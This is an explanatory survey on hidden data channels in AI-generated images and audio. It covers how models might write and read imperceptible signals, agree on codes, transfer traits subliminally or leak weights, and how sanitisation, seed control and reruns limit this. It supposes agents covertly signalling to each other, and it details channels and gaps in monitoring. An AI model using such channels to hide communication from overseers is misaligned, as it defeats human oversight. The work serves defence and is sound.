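A change outside the guarantee could fool the model, though it may not. Extending the guarantee to a change of 1.52 with p at 99% would require noise with a σ of about 0.65, or 167 brightness levels, which would hide most of the picture. If σ stayed at 0.25, the model would have to be wrong on fewer than one noisy copy in a billion. Establishing that with 99.9% confidence would take more than ten billion copies, even if the model gave the same answer every time.

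*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that answer in sentences, using a second classifier to compare the answers. It also shows that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with little loss. This reduces the computation needed, but the guarantee still covers only small changes to the image. It also ensures only that the answer is stable, so if the model misjudges the original image, the method may certify that mistake.

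### What does the assistant's verdict add?

An AI assistant helps a reviewer most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a person misses 5% of banned products in photographs and an assistant misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If a perturbation raises the assistant's miss rate to 96%, the person still recognises most of the products, and about 4.8% get past both. But if the person sees only the images the assistant flags, at least 96% of the products get through. A company can limit this risk by having staff check a random sample of the images the assistant passes.

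When a reviewer and an AI assistant both find nothing wrong with a file, their agreement may be only weak evidence that it contains no hidden payload. The reviewer can't perceive the payload, and an assistant without steganalysis tools probably can't detect it either. Many AI judges are also trained on human ratings, which do little to teach them to respond to details that the raters couldn't perceive.

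Automated judges can also share mistakes. When Alavi and Williamson trained the noise-removal program to raise its SSL-MOS score, its NISQA and UTMOS scores also rose, even as distortion increased. A version of SSL-MOS that they had retrained to resist attacks scored this program's output at 2.77, down from 3.72 before reward training. But the retrained version gave 3.99 to a program that had been trained to raise that version's score. A judge used to train a generator is therefore a poor choice for reviewing its output.

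## Can multimodal models control detail that people cannot perceive?

Two general-purpose models would need three separate abilities to exchange hidden data in pictures. The sender has to write a chosen faint signal, the receiver has to read it, and both need the same code. For example, if a purchasing agent signals through the shade of a bar in a chart, it has to produce the exact shade it intends, the supplier's agent has to notice that shade, and both have to know what it means. Models might have all three abilities and never use them to hide data, so a test of ability doesn't measure that tendency.

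### Three ways to make a picture

How well a model can write a faint signal depends mainly on how it makes the picture:

| Method | What the model controls | Main limit on fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing image tokens | The likely content of each small patch | The tokeniser, the decoder and random sampling |
| Prompting a separate generator | The wording of the prompt | The generator's own noise |
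| Running a program | Every colour value | Access to the software |

Some models generate an image by choosing tokens one after another from a fixed list, the *codebook*, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) describes the tokeniser of Emu3, which represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768. Each token carries at most 15 bits, so all of them together carry at most 61,440 bits. Each token covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which has 192 colour values. The model can't brighten one pixel by one level unless some combination of tokens happens to produce that change.

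The receiver also has trouble recovering the tokens from the finished picture. *BitMark* (2025) turned pictures from Infinity, another generator of this kind, back into tokens. Only about 2.4% of the tokens matched the originals, although 77.4% of the underlying bits did. If the errors were spread evenly, ideal error correction would leave about 0.23 usable bits for each bit written. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) warns that this mismatch may erase a watermark, and *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found that it lowers detection rates.

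In watermarking, the developer's software steers the choice of tokens. *UniMark* (2026), for example, proposes a way to embed a keyed message in the tokens without retraining the generator. A model acting alone sets only the probability of each token, and sampling software then draws one at random. To embed a chosen signal reliably, the model would have to make particular tokens almost certain or repeat the signal many times.

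A model that only prompts a separate generator has much less control over fine detail. It could request many versions of a picture and choose one, but that would convey only a few bits per picture. It could also encode information in visible details. For example, a choice among 16 dog breeds carries four bits, and a reviewer would see the dog without suspecting a message.

A model with programming tools can replace the last bit of every colour value in an image with a few lines of code. It doesn't need to see the image to do this, so tests of its visual perception don't measure this ability. If the company keeps the code, a reviewer can read it, which may be easier than looking for traces in the pixels.

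Some models can also write a picture accurately as text. In *PixelBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to list two to eight colours and then write a grid of numbers that assigns one of those colours to each pixel. When the models drew objects from a written label, at least 98.7% of each model's grids were valid. An image-recognition program picked the right label from 500 options for 91% of the pictures by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

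The benchmark doesn't test hidden signals, but its format could carry them. If two of the colours were almost identical, the choice between them could encode one bit per pixel, or up to 4,096 bits in a 64-by-64 grid. A reviewer who checked the short colour list would notice the near-duplicate at once.

### How faint a change can models notice?

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on pairs of pictures, an original and a distorted copy, increasing the distortion until the model reported a difference. Twelve people took a similar test. The table gives the average PSNR at which each first noticed the change. A higher PSNR means a fainter change.

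| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 41.2 dB | 30.6 dB | 29.6 dB |
| Brightness | 27.6 dB | 18.6 dB | 19.1 dB |
| Blur | 32.0 dB | 32.0 dB | 31.9 dB |
| JPEG compression | 32.8 dB | 33.5 dB | 33.3 dB |
| Transparent text | 68.2 dB | 44.3 dB | 46.1 dB |

For noise, these figures correspond to typical changes of about 2 brightness levels for people and 8 for GPT-4o. Replacing the least significant bit of every pixel value with a random payload gives about 51 decibels, which is fainter than any noise in the test. People had an advantage because they watched for flicker between the two versions. GPT-4o was slightly better than people at noticing JPEG compression. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

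Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, instead showed eight open models single pictures of patterns that varied in fineness and contrast, and asked whether a pattern was visible. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, but some appeared more sensitive to very fine ones, and a hidden channel needs patterns that a model can see and a person can't.

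That result may partly reflect how the models answer. The researchers fitted a curve that assumes a model never reports a pattern in a blank picture, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would seem to have sharper vision than it has. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question.

Models have trouble even with differences that people can see. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) tests ten kinds of subtle difference between pictures, and models struggled with comparisons that people got right. Models can also misread an image when they have its exact colour values. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a grid as text and asked which of ten objects it showed, GPT-6 Astra was right 67.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.2% and Claude Opus 5 35.3%. Reading a hidden bit could be easier than recognising an object, because a model would only need to apply a simple rule to the numbers.

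A model can also react to a faint pattern that it couldn't describe. Adversarial changes of two levels in pixel values can alter a model's answer, so a sender with the receiver's weights could use software to calculate a pattern that produces a chosen response. The receiver doesn't have to identify the pattern as a signal.

There is less evidence for sound. *PitchBench* (2026) tests whether audio models can name the pitch of single tones of varying loudness and duration, and whether they can follow a melody among other notes. Naming a note is a different task from detecting a signal masked by louder sound. Preprocessing, such as lowering the sampling rate, can remove the signal before the model receives it.

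### Agreeing on a code

According to Motwani and colleagues, a sender and receiver must share a set of symbols and rules for encoding and decoding before they can communicate secretly. The methods with the strongest security proofs also need shared keys. Two models might settle on the same rules without discussion by choosing the most obvious option, which economists call a *focal point*. In an image, that could mean hiding the message in the last bit of each pixel's red value, starting at the top left.

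Two models with no shared key face a trade-off, because a code that the receiving model can easily guess is also easy for a reviewer to guess. Copies of the same model might find a less obvious code because they tend to make similar choices. Motwani and colleagues found that generally more capable language models were better at hiding messages in text, but this is only indirect evidence about images and sound.

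### Turning accuracy into bits

A test of hidden signals should compare the model's accuracy with guessing and then convert it into information. If a signal is equally likely to mean 0 or 1, and the receiver reads it correctly with probability p whichever it is, each use carries 1 − h(p) bits, by the same formula that gives the usable share of a message in a diffusion model's initial noise. At 60% accuracy this is about 0.03 bits. The last column below shows how many uses it would take to send a 128-bit encryption key with ideal error correction:

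| Accuracy | Bits per use | Uses for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Impossible |
| 55% | 0.007 | About 17,700 |
| 60% | 0.03 | About 4,400 |
| 75% | 0.19 | About 680 |
| 90% | 0.53 | About 240 |
| 99% | 0.92 | About 140 |

A weak signal can still matter if a model can repeat it in thousands of places in one picture. An accuracy of 40% carries 0.03 bits, the same as 60%, because the receiver can reverse every answer. A test that treats everything below 50% as failure would miss this signal.

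Errors by the sender and receiver combine. If the sender writes the right binary signal 90% of the time and the receiver reads it correctly 80% of the time, the message arrives correctly 74% of the time, including the 2% of cases where both make an error and the errors cancel out. At that accuracy, each signal carries only 0.17 bits, so testing each ability separately would make the channel look better than it is.

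Zhang and colleagues' reading test has ten options per question, so guessing would score 10%. If wrong answers are spread evenly, GPT-6 Astra's 67.5% accuracy corresponds to about 1.4 bits of information per question, out of a possible 3.3. Claude Opus 5's 35.3% corresponds to about 0.3 bits, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12.5% to less than 0.01 bits.

A model can also do well on a small test by luck. If it guesses on 100 two-way questions, it will get at least 60 right about 3% of the time. If researchers tried 25 prompt wordings and reported only the best result, the chance of such a score would rise to about 50%, assuming the results were independent. They should choose the wording on one set of pictures and measure accuracy on another. Half of the pictures should contain no signal, so that a model that always answers "yes" scores no better than chance.

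### Is the ability missing, or only the right test?

No published study seems to have measured how accurately a current general-purpose model can write a chosen imperceptible signal in image or audio tokens, or how accurately another model can read it. The small 2025 trial of three chatbots didn't separate writing errors from reading errors.

Multimodal models may be unable to control detail that people can't perceive. Many models shrink pictures before processing them, and Chen and colleagues found that the image networks inside several models represented mildly distorted pictures almost exactly like the originals. Ordinary training also does little to reward models for reporting details that people can't see.

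But the tests may have missed an ability that the models have. Chen and colleagues found that models noticed smaller changes when the question named the type of distortion. For blur, the threshold fell by an average of 38% across the four models tested this way. The answer format also matters. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, located objects correctly 68.5% of the time when it named a cell in a grid, but only 20.0% of the time when it gave pixel coordinates. Guessing would have scored 11.1%.

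Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training a model on thousands of labelled examples of a faint signal. If the model still scored no better than chance on new pictures, its image processing would probably be removing the signal. They could also train a simple classifier on the output of the image network. If the classifier succeeded but the model failed, the information would be reaching the model without affecting its answers. Neither test would show the limits of what a model with programming tools could do.

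### Has a deployed model hidden data by itself?

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed general-purpose model hiding data in an image, recording or video without being instructed to. CycleGAN hid data without such an instruction, but it was a specialised network in a research experiment, and its training directly rewarded the result.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that models don't produce signals people can't perceive, because a company would have to look for them with suitable detectors or examine the code its models run. Developers' general safety assessments don't settle the question either. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but that is a broad judgement about the model's behaviour.

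To test whether a model tends to hide data, researchers would give it a task where hidden communication helps, provide the necessary tools and never mention steganography. They would then compare its files with those from the same task without that incentive. A separate test with explicit instructions to hide data would show whether the model can do so when it tries.

### Can traits pass between models through images?

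A model could also pass on a preference through training data that looks unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Two studies of this effect involve models that process images, but in both the preference passed through numbers.

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained a "teacher" model to prefer one animal, such as a panda. The teacher then counted coloured shapes in pictures and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. A "student", which started as a copy of the original model, learned from the pictures and numbers. A control student learned from the same pictures, with numbers from a teacher with no preference.

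When asked to choose among six animals, the student picked the panda 40.4% of the time, and the control student picked it 30.5% of the time. Both had trained on the same pictures, so the difference must have come from the numbers. This was the largest effect among 48 combinations of model, animal and method of choosing the numbers. With the other method, the difference for the same model and animal was only 1.6 percentage points.

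In the image-generator experiment by Amjith and colleagues, a student of a teacher model that favored cats produced cat pictures 8.9 percentage points more often for the prompt "My favorite cute creature". Students of a teacher instructed to hate cats also produced more cat pictures, so the training seems to have passed on the topic more than the preference. The researchers could identify nearly every student's trait from the changes in its weights, which gives developers a way to check for effects not visible in the training data.

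Hatami and colleagues explain the effect through the student's weights. If d is the direction in which training moved the teacher's weights, ε the distance they moved and δ the change in the student's weights, then the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d)

The last product is positive if the student moves even partly in the teacher's direction. A small enough step then makes the whole expression negative, so the student becomes more like the teacher. This explanation doesn't depend on the data being numbers, so unrelated pictures from one image generator might influence another copy of it. No published study seems to have tested that.

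It is also unclear how far the existing results generalise. Both studies retrained their student models with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that this method causes the effect. Earlier experiments also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service retrains those models, so these results don't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA.

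## Can hidden content be removed without being found?

Anyone who controls the route between sender and receiver can act as an *active warden* by altering every file that passes. One censor, for example, changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". Such changes can destroy hidden content that no detector could find, but they must leave the files useful.

The idea spread to network security, where researchers built a software version in 2003 and later one from repurposed network switches (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Both overwrite parts of network traffic whose exact value doesn't matter, such as padding. An image has few such parts, because almost every number in it affects the picture slightly.

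*PixelSteganalysis* (2019) gives the main argument for removing hidden content from images, which is that anyone who relies on detection needs a new detector for each new hiding method. At one setting, the paper's cleaning method even brought images with hidden content closer to how they looked before the content was added.

### Rounding, recompression and diffusion

One simple way to remove hidden content is to round colour values more coarsely. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which proposes a filter for files that AI agents send out, rounds each value to one of 64 evenly spaced levels. No value changes by more than two steps, but programs that read a message from either of the last two bits then do no better than guessing. Rounding to 32 levels destroys another bit but changes values by up to four steps, which may be barely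 visible. Rounding erases only small differences, so a message written in larger ones can survive.

Vladimir Frants and Sos Agaian compared several treatments in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*. They used Pulsar to hide 8,192 bytes in each of 64 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Pulsar hides data in random numbers that a diffusion model draws during denoising. They then altered the pictures with these treatments and ran Pulsar's decoder on them.

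Their own treatment adds a little noise, calculates a small change that disrupts how a diffusion model rebuilds the picture, and then denoises the result in one step. A colour-aware version adjusts red, green and blue together to avoid coloured specks.

| Treatment | Bits read correctly | Messages counted as lost | PSNR | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 1.6% | No change | 0.3 ms |
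| One diffusion step | 53.0% | 7.8% | 50.5 dB | 28 ms |
| Mild blur | 52.9% | 12.5% | 38.4 dB | 2 ms |
| Shrinking to 224 by 224 and back | 51.8% | 59.4% | 36.3 dB | 2 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 51.5% | 89.1% | 43.4 dB | 2 ms |
| Adversarial step, colour-aware | 51.4% | 98.4% | 46.3 dB | 83 ms |
| Stronger blur | 51.0% | 100% | 30.4 dB | 2 ms |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 50.7% | 100% | 37.5 dB | 2 ms |
| Adversarial step, basic | 50.5% | 100% | 43.8 dB | 83 ms |

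The third column is misleading, because Frants and Agaian counted a message as delivered if at most 48% of its bits were wrong, and random guessing gets 50% wrong on average. Even in the untouched pictures, 29% of the bits were wrong, so ideal error correction could have delivered only about 1,100 of the 8,192 bytes. It could have delivered about 170 bits after one diffusion step, and about 10 bits after JPEG compression at quality 70. These estimates assume that errors are evenly spread. If they were clustered, more data could be recovered.

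By this measure, every treatment destroyed about 98% or more of what Pulsar could deliver. JPEG at quality 90 and the colour-aware method each left about 40 bits. The colour-aware method took 45 times as long as JPEG but changed the picture less.

The results may not apply to other hiding methods. The sanitiser also used the same public diffusion model as the sender, and a real warden might not be able to identify that model. A sender who expects a treatment can prepare for it. SADBench showed this by retraining a hiding network to withstand Facebook's compression.

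Clearing the last bits is less effective against networks that hide one picture inside another, because they spread the secret across all the bits, as *PixelSteganalysis* explains. Smaller hidden pictures can also withstand more damage. In *Stego Battlefield*, pictures hidden by DeepMIH were recovered at 52.9 decibels when they had an eighth of the cover's resolution, and at 47.2 decibels when they had the full resolution.

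### Regenerating sound

*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that regenerating sound with a neural codec can severely disrupt watermarks added to finished audio, as happened to AudioSeal and WavMark in Juvela's tests.

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* passed marked audio through EnCodec, another neural codec, four times at 24 kilobits per second. The detector then found AudioSeal in 11.2% of clips and WavMark in none. It found DeltaMark, which puts the mark in a compressed representation of the sound, in 89.3%, but recovered the message from only 24.6%. At 3 kilobits per second, it found DeltaMark in 54.6% and recovered the message from 4.1%. A warden can therefore destroy a message while leaving the mark detectable.

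When DeltaMark was trained without EnCodec, its mark was still detectable in 87.0% of clips after four passes, so its robustness comes largely from where it puts the mark. *NeuMark* (2026) similarly spreads a 16-bit message over a codec's own tokens and reports much better survival. A sender who knows the codec can therefore hide data in the information that the codec preserves.

### How much can survive added noise?

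Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives an upper limit:

capacity per value = ½ × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Power is the average squared size of a change. If the hidden signal typically changes each value by one brightness level, and the warden adds noise of three levels, the powers are 1 and 9. The capacity is ½ × log₂(1 + 1/9), or about 0.076 bits per value. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels could therefore still carry about 30 kilobytes of hidden data.

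| Typical size of the noise | PSNR | Capacity per value | Capacity of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 48.1 dB | 0.5 bits | 197 kilobytes |
| 3 levels | 38.6 dB | 0.076 bits | 30 kilobytes |
| 10 levels | 28.1 dB | 0.0072 bits | 2.8 kilobytes |
| 30 levels | 18.6 dB | 0.0008 bits | 315 bytes |

Adding noise of 30 levels would ruin the picture, but in theory the picture could still carry nine hidden 256-bit encryption keys. This is because the receiver can combine millions of values, even though the noise makes each one almost unreadable.

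The formula assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent from value to value, and that the hidden signal may take fractional values. It also assumes that the picture doesn't reduce how much data can be hidden, which is true if the receiver has the original cover. Max Costa proved in 1983 that, in an idealised model, this is also true if only the sender has it. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) cites Moulin and O'Sullivan's fuller theory of how much data can be hidden when distortion is limited.

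A real code may carry far less than the 30-kilobyte limit. With noise of three levels, a receiver that only decides whether each value went up or down is right 63% of the time, which lowers the limit to about 20 kilobytes. Approaching either limit takes very long codes designed for the right noise level, and a sender who doesn't know what the warden will do has to plan for the worst case. Resizing can also shift the receiver's readings away from the positions the sender used. A signal in every colour value would be easy to detect, so a sender who also fears a detector has to use a weaker signal.

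### Messages in the initial noise

Bauer and colleagues hid messages in a diffusion model's initial noise and could still read 98.9% of the bits after JPEG compression at quality 75. Reading Pulsar's bits after compression at quality 70 was close to guessing, though its payload was about 30 times larger.

Initial noise affects visible features of the picture, such as where a dog's fur ends and the sky begins. Brightness may differ by 50 levels or more across that edge, so adding three levels of noise hardly matters, although it would obscure a one-level pixel change. Compression is also designed to preserve visible features. In Shannon's terms, the signal is much stronger than the noise, and the warden can't add enough noise to match it without spoiling the picture.

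However, the receiver can read these messages only by matching each recovered number to its place in the noise. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that cropping away the border and resizing the picture erased a pseudorandom-code watermark, which is stored in the initial noise, and left the picture looking much like the original. A warden may therefore disrupt these messages more effectively with a slight crop than with heavy compression, unless the receiver can work out the crop and reverse it.

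### Messages in visible content

A message hidden in the choice of subject, pose or wording can survive any treatment that preserves meaning. If the breed of a dog encodes the message, a sanitiser that keeps the breed also keeps the message. Ten independent features with 16 options each would carry 40 bits per picture, so seven pictures could carry a 256-bit key.

To remove such a message, the warden has to change what the picture shows. A program could describe the picture in words and generate a new one from the description, using random numbers the sender can't control. If the description is at most 300 characters of plain text, no more than 300 bytes can get through. But the customer gets a different picture, and the description may well include the breed of dog, so a message carried by the breed could survive. Similarly, resynthesising speech from a transcript in a standard voice removes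 messages in pauses and tone, but not those in the choice of words.

Cankaya and colleagues consider having a warden rewrite prompts and media files while preserving their meaning. They leave this to future research because it could make the AI service worse.

### Choosing the seed and rerunning the model

An operator who runs the generator can also prevent some hiding by choosing the random seed, recording it with the prompt and settings, and later running a trusted copy of the model to see whether it produces the same output.

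The user shouldn't choose the seed, because the choice can encode a message. In *Steganography Without Modification* (2026), a receiver who knew the prompt could recover a 32-bit seed from 300 tokens of generated text in about 34 seconds, with up to 100% accuracy. That is only four bytes per response, but the text is ordinary output from an unmodified model.

If the operator isn't trusted either, two parties can choose the seed together. In a *coin-flip protocol*, each party commits to a secret random number before seeing the other's, and they then combine the two. Cankaya and colleagues use this to fill network fields that must be unpredictable, and the same protocol could produce seeds.

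Most research on checking outputs by rerunning the model concerns text. *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether the provider used the declared model, settings and seed. If it did, any differences between the original output and the rerun are harmless numerical noise. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use such a check to detect an attacker who controls a company's server and hides the model's weights in its answers.

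In one system, a secure log records every input, output and seed, and a separate server reruns a random sample. In tests, rounding differences left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. An attacker can choose between the possible tokens at those positions without looking suspicious. If there are two choices each time, 1,000 tokens can carry about 20 hidden bits. That estimate assumes the receiver doesn't know the seed and the attacker can't search through many possible answers.

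A more cautious calculation for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, puts the maximum leak at less than 0.5% of the information in the output. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate for this result as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't alter the log, corrupt the checking server, predict which answers it will check, or send data another way, such as through the timing of messages.

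Attackers can still leak small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that an operator can apply after every response while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The test quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed, but even after 250 responses it missed some who followed the seed closely and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token and 300 tokens per response, 250 responses would leak about 280 bytes, enough for a dozen long passwords.

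### When machines disagree about the picture

The same prompt and seed don't always give the same image. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the graphics processor and on how many requests it handles together, known as the *batch size*. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six image generators and compared pictures made alone with pictures made in a batch:

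| Generator and number format | Identical pictures | Average difference per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1, 16-bit | 100% | 0 levels |
| FLUX 3 Klein, 16-bit | 0% | 0.13 levels |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, 16-bit | 0% | 8.9 levels |
| HiDream-O1, 8-bit floating point | 0% | 19.6 levels |
| Emu3.5, 16-bit | 0% | 34.6 levels |

Emu3.5, which writes image tokens one after another, often produced a quite different picture, probably because one changed token affects all the later ones.

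A check that tolerates such differences leaves room for a message. Suppose the operator accepts any 512 by 512 picture that differs from the rerun by an average of 0.13 levels, as FLUX's pictures did. A sender could change about 13% of the colour values by one level each, and encode up to about 66 kilobytes in which values change and whether they go up or down.

But the differences are reproducible. When Conde and colleagues repeated a run with the same batch and hardware, every picture in their replay tests was identical to the first. An operator can therefore record the batch, processor and software version and require a rerun to match exactly. If a compromised server can choose among eight allowed combinations, its choice carries at most three bits per picture. This check is much stricter than allowing a tolerance, but the checking server needs matching hardware and software.

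### What a rerun reproduces

A rerun can't reveal a message that was already in the prompt. If a purchasing agent's prompt asks for a chart with a bar in the shade that signals its price, the trusted copy draws the same chart, and the check passes. Cankaya and colleagues say their system doesn't limit messages hidden in prompts.

The operator could rerun the agent as well, but a rerun only detects departures from the model, so it can't find a signal that the model itself produces. An agent whose training led it to choose that shade would choose it again. Rinberg and colleagues say their method offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. A rerun wouldn't expose CycleGAN's hidden data either, because its first network would turn the same photograph into the same map with the same faint signal.

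### The costs

Sanitisation reduces the quality of every file, including the vast majority that contain no message. A loss that nobody notices in a holiday picture may be unacceptable in a medical scan or court evidence. An organisation can keep the originals in-house and send out only altered copies, but recipients who need exact files will require an exception, which a sender could exploit.

Treatments that destroy payloads can also destroy the developer's watermark. A signed provenance record that covers the exact contents of a file stops matching after even a small alteration. The operator can sanitise the file first, then add a new watermark and sign the result, but the software that does this needs protection because it could itself hide data. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* reports that watermark removal can leave recognisable traces. An investigator who finds them in a sanitised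 picture may suspect an attack, unless the organisation documents its normal processing.

The amount of computation needed varies widely. At the speeds Frants and Agaian measured, JPEG compression of a million small pictures takes about half an hour, while their adversarial method takes 23 hours on one graphics processor. Rerunning every output would roughly double the computation needed to generate images. Checking text takes less computation because a language model can examine all the tokens in a finished answer at once, while a diffusion model generally has to repeat its steps in order.

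Random checks take less computation than checking every output, but they can miss rare messages. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. If only ten of a million outputs carry a payload, an operator must rerun about 260,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of checking at least one of the ten.
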